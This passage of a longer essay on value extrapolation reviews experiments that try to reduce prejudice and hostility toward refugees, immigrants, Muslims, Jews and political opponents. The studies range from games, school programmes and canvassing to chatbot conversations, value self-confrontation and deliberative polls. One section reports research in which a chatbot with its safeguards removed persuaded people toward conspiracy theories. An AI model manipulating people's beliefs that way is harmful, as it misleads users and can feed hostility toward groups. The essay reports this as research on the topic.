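Simonovits and colleagues checked in several ways whether dropout had biased their results. Participants' prejudice, measured in 2009, years before the experiment, did not predict who dropped out of the first survey. Participants who read poorly were more likely to quit the game. The researchers also calculated that, under extreme assumptions about the missing people, the reduction in prejudice in the later survey could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.34σ.

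Players also warmed towards refugees, by about 6 points on the thermometer, but not towards homeless people, politicians or doctors. This makes it less likely that the game had just put them in a good mood. Players were also about 11 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for Jobbik, a far-right party.

Adida and colleagues tried a shorter exercise on a nationally representative sample of 5,400 Americans in the weeks before the 2016 election. Participants imagined fleeing persecution in a war-torn country, then wrote down what they would carry, where they would go and what would be hardest. Afterwards, they could write an anonymous letter to the next president in support of admitting Syrian refugees. Some people attacked refugees in their letters instead, so the researchers read the letters and counted only the supportive ones.

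Overall, 20.8% of those who did the exercise wrote a supportive letter, compared with 18.8% of the control group. Half of the participants did not get the chance to write until about eight days later, and among them the exercise made no difference. The exercise didn't improve attitudes towards refugees, even in the short run. Adida and colleagues think it prompted people who already sympathized with refugees to act. If so, it would have done nothing for Martin or Dale, and perhaps nothing for Ruth.

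### A school curriculum in Turkey

All of these exercises lasted minutes or hours. In *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools*, Alan, Baysan and colleagues tested a much longer programme in 80 Turkish primary schools that had taken in many Syrian refugees. More than 6,500 children took part, 16% of them refugees. In 40 schools chosen at random, teachers spent three hours a week from November 2018 to May 2019 on games, stories and animated films about how other people think and feel. None of the material mentioned ethnicity. Children in the other 40 schools spent the same hours together on activities such as art and hygiene, so extra contact cannot explain the results.

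Staff logged serious violence between pupils over ten school days, and it was more than 60% lower in the schools with the curriculum. Friendships and offers of help crossed ethnic lines more often, and ethnic segregation in the classroom fell by 15% to 21%. But children did not report significantly less bullying, and teachers did not give better marks for conduct.

The curriculum also made the children kinder to strangers, which contact often fails to do. In a dictator game, they were 7 percentage points more likely to give something to an anonymous child, and 10 points more likely when they knew the child was a refugee.

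Alan and colleagues looked for the reason. The clearest change was that children said they made more effort to understand other people's points of view, and the study did not find that reduced ethnic bias explained the result. The programme may have made children more considerate towards everybody, with refugees benefiting because they had been treated worst. If so, it is encouraging evidence about indifference, which worried Yudkowsky as much as hatred did, but weaker evidence about hatred of a particular group.

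The final measurements took place in the same month the programme ended, so they don't show whether the change lasted. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teaching Students Perspective-taking to Mitigate Social Exclusion of Refugee Children in Turkey* describes a follow-up in middle school, with new classmates, but the researchers were still collecting the data. The participants were also third and fourth graders, whose attitudes may be easier to change than adults'.

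### What makes an effect last

The effects that lasted a month or more came from the Hungarian game and from conversations that included a particular person's story. The American exercise asked people to invent a refugee's experience for themselves, and its effect was gone within eight days. Detailed stories may explain the difference, but the game and the American exercise also differed in length, country and outcome, and nobody randomly assigned people to one or the other.

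The canvassing experiments provide better evidence because they did randomize some of the ingredients.

| Ingredient | Did researchers randomize it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of stories added to arguments | Yes | Larger effect |
| A story about an outgroup member | Yes | Lasting effect |
| Recalling a similar experience | Yes | No detectable benefit |
| Listening without judgement | Yes | No detectable benefit |
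| Talking at the door or by telephone | No, the two experiments used different voters | Smaller effect by telephone |
| Length of the conversation | Only together with its content | Unclear |

Even these experiments mostly tested what makes a conversation change attitudes at all. Arguments about immigration had no clear effect in the first week, so there was no effect that could fade. To find out what makes a change last, researchers would need to compare methods that work equally well at first and see whose effects fade sooner. Broockman and Kalla suggested in 2016 that effortful thinking might have made the change in Miami last, but acknowledged that they had not tested this. *Listen for a change* provides some evidence against it, because participants who thought more deeply about the conversation were no more persuaded five weeks later. However, thinking a little more during a video call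 is a poor proxy for years of reflection.

It is also unclear whether a story improves people's judgment or bypasses it. Kalla and Broockman chose stories partly because earlier research suggested that people argue with stories less than with claims and see them as less manipulative. A listener who thought more critically might discount one sympathetic immigrant, as Martin might discount one decent mechanic. Or the listener might realize he had never considered how his preferred policy would affect anyone, and then one story could be enough to make him reconsider.

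The canvassers told stories meant to make voters more tolerant. Martin's neighbour, whose house a refugee burgled, could tell a story that might have the opposite effect. The attack advertisements in Miami come closest to a test of hostile messages. Their effect faded while that of the conversations lasted, but a television advertisement is much less personal than a neighbour at the door. People who knew everything would have heard both kinds of story, and these experiments don't show which kind would influence them more.

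## Experiments that correct beliefs about other groups

A fairly direct test of Yudkowsky's first clause, in which people know more, is to tell people something true about an outgroup and see whether they become less hostile to it. Accurate crime figures will make Martin less hostile only if he believes them and his attitude changes along with the belief. If he stays hostile, an experiment that measures only his attitude can't show which step failed.

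### Facts about immigrants

The political scientist John Sides recalls on Good Authority that in one survey, Americans thought 28% of the population was foreign-born when the true figure was 12%. People who overestimate a group's size might feel threatened by it, and the true figure could reassure them. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years by showing the correct figure to only some participants.

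In one experiment, estimates of the immigrant population fell by 6 percentage points among people who saw the actual figure and by 11 points among those whose guesses the researchers explicitly corrected, according to an account by Sides quoted in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018). Attitudes did not consistently change, and participants with a more accurate idea of the number of immigrants held much the same views as before on how immigration affects the country and whether there should be less of it.

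The number of immigrants may not be what bothered people. Someone who thinks immigrants are lazy can object to them whether they make up 12% or 28% of the population. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2022), in *Immigration and Redistribution*, surveyed people in six countries and found that they misjudge both how many immigrants there are and what they are like. According to a summary of the research, also called *Immigration and Redistribution*, the perceived share of immigrants does little to explain support for immigration, but their perceived work ethic and education predict it strongly. These are correlations, and people who already dislike immigrants may think they are lazy for that reason.

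Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) corrected several beliefs at once in *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants*. They asked Americans to guess five statistics, including immigrants' share of the population and their rates of unemployment and imprisonment, and then told half of them the right answers. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020) reports that the informed half became more favourable to legal immigrants, and that this also happened in groups that had been opposed to immigration, such as Republicans. The improvement was still there a month later, although participants were by then slightly overestimating the figures again.

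This is the most encouraging result about facts, but one of the questions was itself partly factual. It asked whether immigrants had brought the country more disadvantages than advantages over the past ten years. After seeing the prison statistics, Martin could lower his estimate of the damage and answer more favourably, while still hoping that the refugees would leave.

Correcting a belief about immigrants also makes people think about immigrants, which can have its own effect. *Misperceptions About Immigration and Support for Redistribution* (2018), a column by Alesina and colleagues reposted on Naked Capitalism, describes an experiment that randomly varied whether people answered questions about immigration before or after questions about redistributing income. People asked about immigration first supported less redistribution, even though they had been given no information about immigrants.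 Alesina and colleagues found that telling people the true number and origins of immigrants mainly acted as a reminder of immigration too, while information about how hard immigrants work had some positive effect. An average effect of zero could therefore come from a helpful correction and a harmful reminder that cancel out.

Some facts may change people's views on immigration policy even though they aren't about immigrants' character. *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views* (Kustov and Landgrave, 2023) found that telling Americans how difficult it is to immigrate legally raised their support for more open policies. The paper suggests that earlier corrections failed because the information wasn't relevant. Martin might similarly learn how few legal routes the refugees had and favour opening more, without thinking any better of the refugees themselves.

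### Beliefs about what opponents want

Some hostility is defensive. If Martin thought that most refugees would gladly see him beaten up, he might support beating them up first. Researchers have studied this in the United States among supporters of rival parties. Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025) note that these supporters commonly overestimate how many of their opponents support extreme policies. Support for violence is also much closer to a hostile preference than a low score on a feeling thermometer is.

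In 2022, Mernyk and colleagues reported that partisans greatly overestimated their opponents' support for political violence, and that their own support fell when they learned the true level. It was still lower about a month later. One would expect this if the hostility were defensive.

The largest test of such methods is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, for which academics and practitioners designed 25 short treatments. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tried them on about 32,000 Americans and measured three outcomes: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Most treatments reduced animosity. Those that reduced it most introduced sympathetic people with different political beliefs or emphasized an identity that both parties share.

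Only ten of the 25 treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices or for violence, and half of those ten worked by correcting beliefs about the other party. A treatment can therefore make people warmer towards their opponents without making them less willing to see their opponents harmed or cheated.

Other researchers doubt that corrections do even this much. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* reviews 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and finds the evidence weak. Its own preregistered experiments, with 2,846 people, changed what Americans believed about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. The corrections did not consistently reduce participants' animosity or their own support for violence or undemocratic practices. The paper also reports that many people's perceptions of their opponents vary so much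 over time that ordinary fluctuation would probably outweigh the effect of a correction within a month.

The paper concludes that people hold these perceptions too weakly for them to be an important cause of hostility. But a survey answer may be a poor measure of the belief that matters. Someone who says that 40% of the other party supports violence may have made up the number on the spot to express a general feeling of danger. A researcher who corrects his answer to 10% may leave that feeling unchanged.

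In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, Druckman (2023) found that the corrections had no effect when participants also saw competing information, as they usually would outside an experiment. This is another weakness, and a serious one for a campaign, but it matters less for value extrapolation because a person who knew everything would know which competing claim was true.

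The benefits tend not to last, whatever the method. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood argue that the effects of depolarization treatments are generally small and brief. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier brief online treatments whose effects had mostly decayed within two weeks.

### Debunking by chatbot

Unlike a printed statistic, a chatbot built on a large language model can respond to each person's own reasons for a belief. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) reports that belief fell by 19% after three rounds of conversation, compared with 3% in the control group, and that the effect was undiminished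 two months later. Corrections can evidently last, but the study measured belief in a conspiracy theory, not hostility towards other people.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues then applied the method to beliefs about a hated group. They recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some participants debated their belief with a chatbot, some chatted about working from home, and some only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

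On a 100-point scale, the debate lowered confidence in the theory by 13 points relative to the chat about working from home. Favourability towards Jews rose by only about 1 point on average, which could be due to chance. Most of these participants didn't rate Jews unfavourably to begin with, but among the 266 who did, favourability rose by 7 points. It also rose by 6 points relative to those who had only read the warning, so a wish to appear respectable probably doesn't explain the result.

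Surprisingly, most believers in an antisemitic conspiracy theory did not report disliking Jews. Some were probably hiding their dislike. Others may hold the theory as a vague opinion about powerful people, in which case debunking it corrects a false belief without reducing hostility toward Jews.

Rabb and colleagues surveyed 896 of the participants again about five weeks later. In the group that had debated the chatbot, average confidence in the theory fell from 82 before the debate to 67 just after it, and had risen only to 70 by the follow-up. The researchers estimate that about half of the change in favourability also lasted among participants who were initially unfavourable. However, that estimate compares each person's early and late changes. A direct comparison of the randomized groups, which is stronger evidence, found a lasting effect on belief but no clear one on favourability. That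 comparison included few people, so a modest lasting effect on favourability is still possible.

### Facts compared with other kinds of conversation

To find out whether facts work better than other methods, researchers have to test both on similar people. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, randomly assigned people in Britain and Kenya to different conversations with the same model. In one, the model used official statistics to correct participants' misconceptions about refugees. In another, participants played a refugee leaving home or arriving at a border, and described what they thought and felt in that role.

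In the first British experiment, correcting misconceptions had no clear effect on willingness to support refugees or on policy views, while the roleplay raised support by 10 points out of 100. In Kenya, with only about 40 people per condition, corrections raised support by 7 points and the roleplay by 13. The roleplay took twice as long as the corrections, but it still had a larger effect when the researchers adjusted for time. None of the conversations in either country changed general perceptions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seem.

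It's hard to tell why the corrections in Britain failed, because the study didn't measure whether people still held the misconceptions afterward. The chatbot may have changed their beliefs without changing their attitudes, or they may not have believed the chatbot.

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues also found stories more promising than information alone. They had a chatbot imitate deep canvassing with 1,108 Americans and examined which parts of the conversations were associated with a change in attitude. The best predictor was the chatbot telling a concrete story about an immigrant after the participant said they had no such experience. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. Human canvassers' arguments likewise had no clear effect without stories.

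Information about what outgroup members think worked better. Lira Luttges and colleagues had 500 Democrats and Republicans talk for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot posing as a typical member of the other party. Democrats had thought the average Republican opposed green products, but the average Republican mildly supports them. After the conversations, participants' estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their feelings were 4 points warmer on the thermometer. Participants whose beliefs improved more also warmed more.

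The chatbots were more extreme than the real partisans they represented, but they still helped because participants' own guesses were often further from the truth. In another of the experiments, participants chose between talking to a real opponent and contemplating their own death for three minutes. A five-minute conversation about immigration raised the share who chose to talk to the opponent from 61% to 67%.

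Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied whether a chatbot claimed to belong to the participant's party and whether it agreed with the participant on an issue. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, had a chatbot argue for transgender rights by appealing to each participant's moral values. The table gives the effects on attitudes, in points out of 100 unless otherwise noted.

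| Experiment | What the chatbot did | Effect straight away | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabb and colleagues | Debunked an antisemitic conspiracy theory | 7 points, among the initially unfavourable | No clear effect after five weeks |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, second British experiment | Led a roleplay as a refugee | 8 points | 6 points after two weeks, possibly chance |
| Costello and colleagues | Exchanged stories about immigrants | 0.12σ less prejudice | 3 points less prejudice after five weeks |
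| Lira Luttges and colleagues, follow-up experiment | Posed as a typical opponent | 10 points | 1 point after one week, possibly chance |
| Kim and colleagues | Posed as an opponent who agreed | 4 points | No clear effect after a month |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Appealed to moral values | 4 points | 2 points after one week, possibly chance |

Only the exchange of stories still had a clear effect at the later survey. *Deep canvassing using AI*, an earlier version of the same paper, put the remaining effects of that exchange at 30% to 40% of their initial size. More than half of the participants in Crabtree and colleagues' study did not return after a week, so that study's later figure is especially uncertain.

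Attitudes may fade because the beliefs behind them fade. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had met an agreeable opponent thought that the other party's position was 11 points closer to their own. A month later, both that belief and the warmth had disappeared. If attitudes fade only because people forget, these results understate how much knowledge could improve them, because an extrapolated person would not forget. But the participants who debated antisemitic theories mostly kept their doubts about those theories, and it isn't clear that they kept any of their new goodwill.

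### Using the same methods to increase hostility

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. When a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for the theory, belief rose by 14 points, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12. The ordinary version had nearly the same effects. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more informative.

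Debunking false claims had some advantages over promoting them. Debunking shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion, and a later correction more than reversed the increase in belief that promotion had caused. When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, promotion raised belief by less than 5 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.

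These experiments measured belief, but there is a little evidence that hostility can follow. Rabb and colleagues cite a British experiment in which 57 people read that Jews had stayed away from work on 9/11 and became more prejudiced against Jews. Jeboda and colleagues tested for harm more directly. They had a chatbot tell some White Americans that Latin American immigrants were a separate and perhaps incompatible group, and tell others about a shared American identity. Participants whose language moved closer to the divisive message were less willing to help immigrants. But they may have been less willing from the start, and repeated the message because they agreed with it.

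An instruction to be accurate protects people from invented atrocities, but not from a one-sided selection of real ones. Researchers trying to reduce prejudice also select which facts to present, just as the canvassers selected which stories to tell.

### How much hostility rests on correctable belief

A false belief could support a great deal of hostility even if correcting it changes attitudes only slightly, because most corrections leave much of the belief in place. In Rabb and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated Jews unfavourably started at about 29 out of 100 for favourability and gained 7 points after a conversation that lowered belief by around 13 points from 82. If favourability kept rising at the same rate until the belief was gone, it would reach about 75 (29 + 82 × 7.3 ÷ 13.1). Nobody has tested whether it would, and the last few points of belief might be the hardest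 to change.

By the same reasoning, correcting beliefs about the size of the immigrant population would change attitudes very little. Estimates became 11 points more accurate and attitudes did not change, so there is no reason to expect more from a perfect estimate. The experiments suggest that some hostility rests on beliefs about what members of a group do and want, and very little on beliefs about how many of them there are. They don't support a single percentage for how much hostility rests on such beliefs, partly because most of them measured warmth or policy views.

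When a correction does not change attitudes, the information may have been too weak. It may have addressed a belief that matters little to attitudes, such as a group's share of the population, or it may have failed to convince people. In that case, full information would fix the problem, and the experiments would underestimate how much extrapolation would change attitudes.

People may also resist the conclusion. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) corrected Americans' beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare. Attitudes barely changed, and they point to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts". Martin might accept the burglary figures and then say his real concern is the waiting list for council housing. If he were given more facts, he might just find another complaint. He would need to notice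 that his reasons keep changing while his conclusion stays the same, and that takes better thinking as well as more knowledge.

Finally, the preference may never have rested on the belief, as with Dale's wish or the landlord's dislike of refugees.

Martin and Dale could look alike in a short experiment, because both would accept the correction and neither would change his attitude. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep correcting Martin's reasons until he had none left. None of these experiments went that far, so they can't show whether he would then let the refugees stay or still want them gone.

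## Experiments in which people examine their own values or deliberate

Someone like Martin, who finds a new complaint about refugees each time an old one fails, might notice the pattern if somebody asked him to compare his own beliefs with one another. Several teams of psychologists have tried something like this, telling people little about the outgroup but pointing out a conflict among their existing values or beliefs. Political scientists have instead given ordinary citizens balanced briefings and a weekend to argue. Of all the experiments on prejudice, these come closest to the kind of reflection that value extrapolation would involve.

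### Freedom and equality

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a method known as value self-confrontation at Michigan State University. He thought that people have thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and that their values and attitudes contain contradictions they have never noticed. Other researchers created inconsistency by getting people to act against their beliefs, or by telling them that people they admired disagreed with them. Rokeach wanted to show people the inconsistencies they already had. A session went roughly like this:

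1. Students ranked 18 values, including freedom and equality, in order of importance.
2. They saw how earlier students had ranked the same values, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The researchers commented that those students apparently cared more about their own freedom than about other people's.
3. They saw that people who supported civil rights demonstrations ranked equality higher than people who opposed them.
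4. They compared these results with their own rankings.

A control group ranked the values but saw none of the comparisons. Rokeach followed both groups for 15 to 17 months, and the students who had seen the comparisons still ranked equality higher than before. A few months after the session, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sent students in both groups a letter inviting them to join for a dollar. Those who had seen the comparisons were more than twice as likely to respond, although most students in both groups didn't. The letter didn't mention the experiment, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the difference.

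In 1979, stations in one part of Washington state broadcast a television version that invited viewers to compare their own values with those of other Americans. Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube published the results in 1984. People who watched without interruption later ranked equality higher, and gave more money to related causes, than people in a city that didn't receive the programme. But they had chosen to sit through half an hour about their values, so they may have been more receptive to begin with.

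Besides revealing a contradiction, Rokeach's researchers told students what their rankings meant. A student who ranked equality low because he thought freedom for everyone already covered most of it would still have heard that people like him were indifferent to everyone else. In a dissertation at the same university, Brown tested which parts of the wording mattered. One version of the argument replaced freedom with happiness and removed the words "civil rights", and it had no detectable effect. Another version replaced only freedom, and students' ranking of equality rose over six weeks, much as it had for Rokeach. If pointing out any contradiction were enough, both versions should have worked. Brown suspected that the mention of civil rights made students feel selfish.

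Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, gave the treatment to two groups of students who had all ranked equality between 13th and 18th. The low ranking appeared to conflict with how students in the first group saw themselves, but to fit how those in the second did. Five weeks later, equality had risen in the first group's rankings but not clearly in the second's. Grube had predicted this, on the theory that people change their values only in directions that protect their self-esteem.

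This is probably the closest thing to a direct test of CEV's clause about the people we wish we were. The first group resembles Yudkowsky's original Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to hate nobody. The second resembles the version of Fred who thinks he owes it to his brother to hate Steve. Self-confrontation seems to change people like the first Fred and leave people like the second mostly unchanged. However, the participants were college students, and ranking equality low is very different from hating someone.

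### Blaming all Muslims but not all Christians

Collective blame means holding a whole group responsible for what a few of its members did. Because it can make revenge on uninvolved people seem fair, it is closer to a hostile preference than coldness is. Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, asked 193 non-Muslim Americans how responsible Muslims in general were for the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. The average answer was 36 out of 100. People who blamed Muslims more were more prejudiced against them and more willing to sign petitions against them.

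The researchers then tried out eight short videos, and only one clearly reduced blame. In it, a Muslim American woman points out that people blame all Muslims for attacks by Muslims but do not blame all Christians for Christian extremists. A video can work for many reasons, including a likeable speaker, so Bruneau and colleagues replaced it with a series of questions:

1. How responsible are you, and how responsible are White Americans, for massacres by particular White extremists, such as the man who shot nine Black churchgoers in 2015?
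2. How responsible is Ahmad, a bank teller in Jordan, for the bombing of Brussels airport?
3. How responsible are Muslims in general for an attack by Muslim extremists?

Average answers to the first two questions were about 10 or lower. The table shows how much participants then blamed Muslims, on average out of 100, compared with people who saw no video or answered no earlier questions.

| Experiment | People compared | Blame, control group | Blame, treated group | Reduction in prejudice |
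|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 350 | 30 | 21 | 0.21σ, possibly chance |
| Video, repeated | 389 | 30 | 20 | 0.26σ |
| Questions | 305 | 35 | 18 | 0.20σ, possibly chance |
| Questions, repeated in two versions | 585 | 34 | 11 | 0.20σ |

Answering the questions cut blame by half or more. In the repeat, the effect on blame was 0.86σ, one of the largest in research on prejudice, while the effect on prejudice was a much more ordinary 0.20σ. The difference may be partly because the blame question came at the end of a run of nearly identical questions. Someone who had just answered close to zero for himself, for White people and for Ahmad would look foolish choosing 60 for Muslims in general. The prejudice questions were worded differently, so there was less pressure to answer them consistently. People who had answered the questions were also less willing to sign anti-Muslim petitions (0.26σ),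 so the effect went a little beyond the scale.

In the same experiment, Bruneau and colleagues tried correcting people's factual beliefs. They asked people to guess, for example, how many murders Muslim extremists had committed in the United States since 2001, then gave them a much lower figure. The corrections had no detectable effect on blame or any other outcome measured.

All of these measurements came straight after the treatment, and the participants were online workers. *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola, 2020) addressed both limits with a preregistered study in Spain that followed people for a year. *Simple “hypocrisy intervention” reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that participants read about attacks by White Europeans, then about an Islamic State attack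 in France and a Muslim woman who owned a bakery there. Afterwards, average blame of Muslims was about 16, compared with 44 in the control group.

Between the first survey and the second, Muslim extremists carried out a large attack in Spain. The people who had done the exercise blamed Muslims less for it, and expressed less hostility toward them, than the control group did. Most treatments face an easier test, since few hostile messages are as strong as an actual atrocity. A month after the exercise, they still blamed Muslims clearly less. The paper reports that the effects also persisted after a year, but Reynolds describes the difference in blame by then as only a trend.

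The exercise had the largest effect on people who said they valued consistency. If reflection makes people more consistent, the exercise should work on more of them, which would support value extrapolation. But it works by showing people that two of their judgments conflict, and some hostile people's judgments don't conflict. For example, Dale could agree that Ahmad is blameless and still want him to suffer.

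It's also unclear whether people blamed less or only expressed less blame. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* suggests that the exercise makes people doubt their standing to blame anyone. They may feel, for example, that they can't condemn all Muslims when their own group has produced murderers. Someone who thinks this may stay angry but stop expressing it, although holding back may also soften the anger in time. If he only held back, his volition would contain much the same hostility as before.

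### Breaking a habit that people already dislike

The psychologist Patricia Devine treats unintended bias as a bad habit that people can break if they are motivated to, notice when they are doing it, and have something to do instead. *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias* (Devine, Forscher and colleagues, 2012) describes a training session based on this idea. Participants take the Implicit Association Test and see their score, learn how bias affects Black people, and practise five techniques, such as replacing a stereotyped thought and taking another person's perspective. In the original trial, with 91 students, implicit bias fell and stayed lower for up to eight weeks, whereas such changes normally disappear within days.

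A larger trial did not replicate the training's effect on implicit bias. In *Breaking the prejudice habit*, Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 292 students and measured them every other day for two weeks. Implicit bias fell by the same amount in the trained and control groups, probably because retaking the test tends to lower scores anyway. The frequent testing might also have hidden a real effect, a possibility Forscher and colleagues leave open.

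By the end of the two weeks, however, the trained students' concern about discrimination had risen by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale relative to the control group, or roughly 0.2σ. They were also more likely to describe an incident of bias and call it wrong. They did not use the techniques much, reporting an average of about nine uses in two weeks. For each of the five techniques, the most common number of uses was zero.

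Two years later, the researchers invited the same students to comment on an essay for the campus newspaper, without telling them it was connected to the earlier study. The essay argued that racial stereotypes are useful and harmless. 79% of those who had taken the training posted a comment disagreeing with it, compared with 48% of the control group. But the two groups didn't clearly differ in how much they disagreed in private, or in how much they gave to a charity that fights discrimination. Only 77 of the 292 students finished this survey, so it could easily have missed small differences, and the large difference in public comments may be an overestimate.

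If the result is real, the training mainly made people more willing to object when someone else defended prejudice. That could matter in an extrapolation where people influence one another, because a few more objections might change what everyone else considers acceptable. The result is much weaker evidence that anyone's own hostility went away.

In a still larger trial, Molly Carnes and colleagues tested the approach on bias against women in 92 university departments. Staff in the departments that received the workshop became more confident that they could promote equality, but there was no corresponding drop in their implicit bias.

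The programme also depends on participants wanting to change. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Empowering people to break the prejudice habit* describes motivation as necessary but not sufficient. Before the training, students in the 2017 trial already rated their warmth towards Black people at 76 out of 100 on average, and their personal motivation to avoid prejudice at 7.3 out of 9. The trial therefore gives some evidence about people who disown their prejudice, and surveys can estimate how many such people there are. But it gives almost none about Dale, who would not regard his hatred as a habit to break.

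### Deliberation with balanced information

A Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, surveys a representative sample of people and then brings them together, usually for a weekend. They read briefing materials that set out the arguments on each side, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question experts and politicians. At the end they privately answer the survey again. The difference between the two surveys is supposed to show how public opinion would change if people had a good chance to think about the issues.

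In 2007, Bulgarians held a deliberative poll on policy towards the Roma. *Deliberating in Deep Divisions* (Siu, Fishkin and Giles, 2014) describes the Roma as often living in extreme poverty, sometimes isolated in ghettos, with poor schooling and few jobs. According to Participedia, most participants changed their positions on housing, education and the number of Roma in public office. Stanford University summarizes the result as support for integrating the Roma into Bulgarian society.

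This is encouraging, because hostility to the Roma is widespread and the participants were not students. But they answered questions about policy, so a participant could decide that segregated schools waste money and produce unemployment, and vote to close them, without liking the Roma any better.

The weekend also combined several treatments. Kim, Fishkin and Luskin, in *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts*, tested deliberation as a form of contact in two Deliberative Polls, and concluded that it can improve relations between groups. If people changed because they spent a weekend with members of the outgroup, then more time to think alone would not have the same effect. An Australian citizens' jury provides some evidence against this explanation. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that its members changed their minds mostly while they were taking in information, before the formal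 discussion began. However, that jury was considering the future of a road, which didn't involve attitudes towards an outgroup.

The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss five subjects, including immigration. A control group answered the same surveys from home. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that supporters of the two parties moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. The share of Republicans who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the country fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democrats became less supportive of some of their own party's more expensive proposals, so the organizers had not simply pushed everyone to the left. Each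 side also warmed to the other by more than 10 points on the feeling thermometer, a much larger change than most brief treatments produce.

In a follow-up about a year later, Fishkin and others found that the deliberators differed from the control group in both their voting intentions and their actual votes, and attributed this to greater engagement with politics. So a weekend of deliberation can still influence people a year later, but a difference in voting doesn't show that the warmth lasted. People who agree to spend four days discussing politics with strangers may also be unusually open to the other side.

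### Discussion among the like-minded

Discussion can have the opposite effect when the participants already agree. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about 60 people in Colorado, half from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and half from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They asked groups of about six people from the same city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, people in Boulder were more liberal on these subjects, people in Colorado Springs were more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less with each other. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after, so they were not just going along with the others in public.

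Psychologists use the term group polarization for discussion that moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. A group whose members lean one way comes up with more arguments for that side than against it, so each person hears new reasons for what they already thought. People also grow more confident when others agree with them, and some shift their position to match a group that turns out to be more extreme than they had assumed.

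The same thing happens with prejudice. In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop sorted high-school students by how prejudiced they were and had them discuss racial issues with students like themselves. The discussions made the more prejudiced groups more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups less so. If Dale spent an evening discussing refugees with five friends who shared his views, he would probably come home with new reasons to hate them.

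Deliberative Polls seem to avoid polarization, perhaps because they mix people with different views, supply arguments for both sides, use moderators and don't ask groups to agree. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 21 of these polls, covering 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, and found no routine or strong tendency for groups to polarize. If anything, groups moved slightly towards the middle.

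That paper counts a change as a distortion if it moves people further from the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and thought. Value extrapolation sets almost the same standard. Nobody can observe those attitudes, so the absence of polarization doesn't show that people got closer to them. In Colorado Springs, too, participants may have felt that they had simply thought the matter through.

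An AI that extrapolated people "together" would therefore have to decide who talks to whom. Most people spend their lives mainly among others like them. Keeping those social circles in the extrapolation could strengthen hatred that mixing them would weaken, and hostile people might not authorize the mixing.

### Which way people resolve an inconsistency

A person can learn from a conflict between two of his beliefs that something has to change, but not which belief to change. In each of the experiments on self-examination, participants could have resolved the conflict in at least one way that left their hostility unchanged.

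| Inconsistency | What the researchers hoped for | Another way out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking freedom high and equality low | Value equality more | Accept caring mostly about one's own freedom |
| Blaming all Muslims but not all Christians | Blame Muslims less | Blame Christians more, or find a difference between the cases |
| Expecting to act with more bias than one thinks right | Act with less bias | Lower the standard, or decide that one isn't biased after all |

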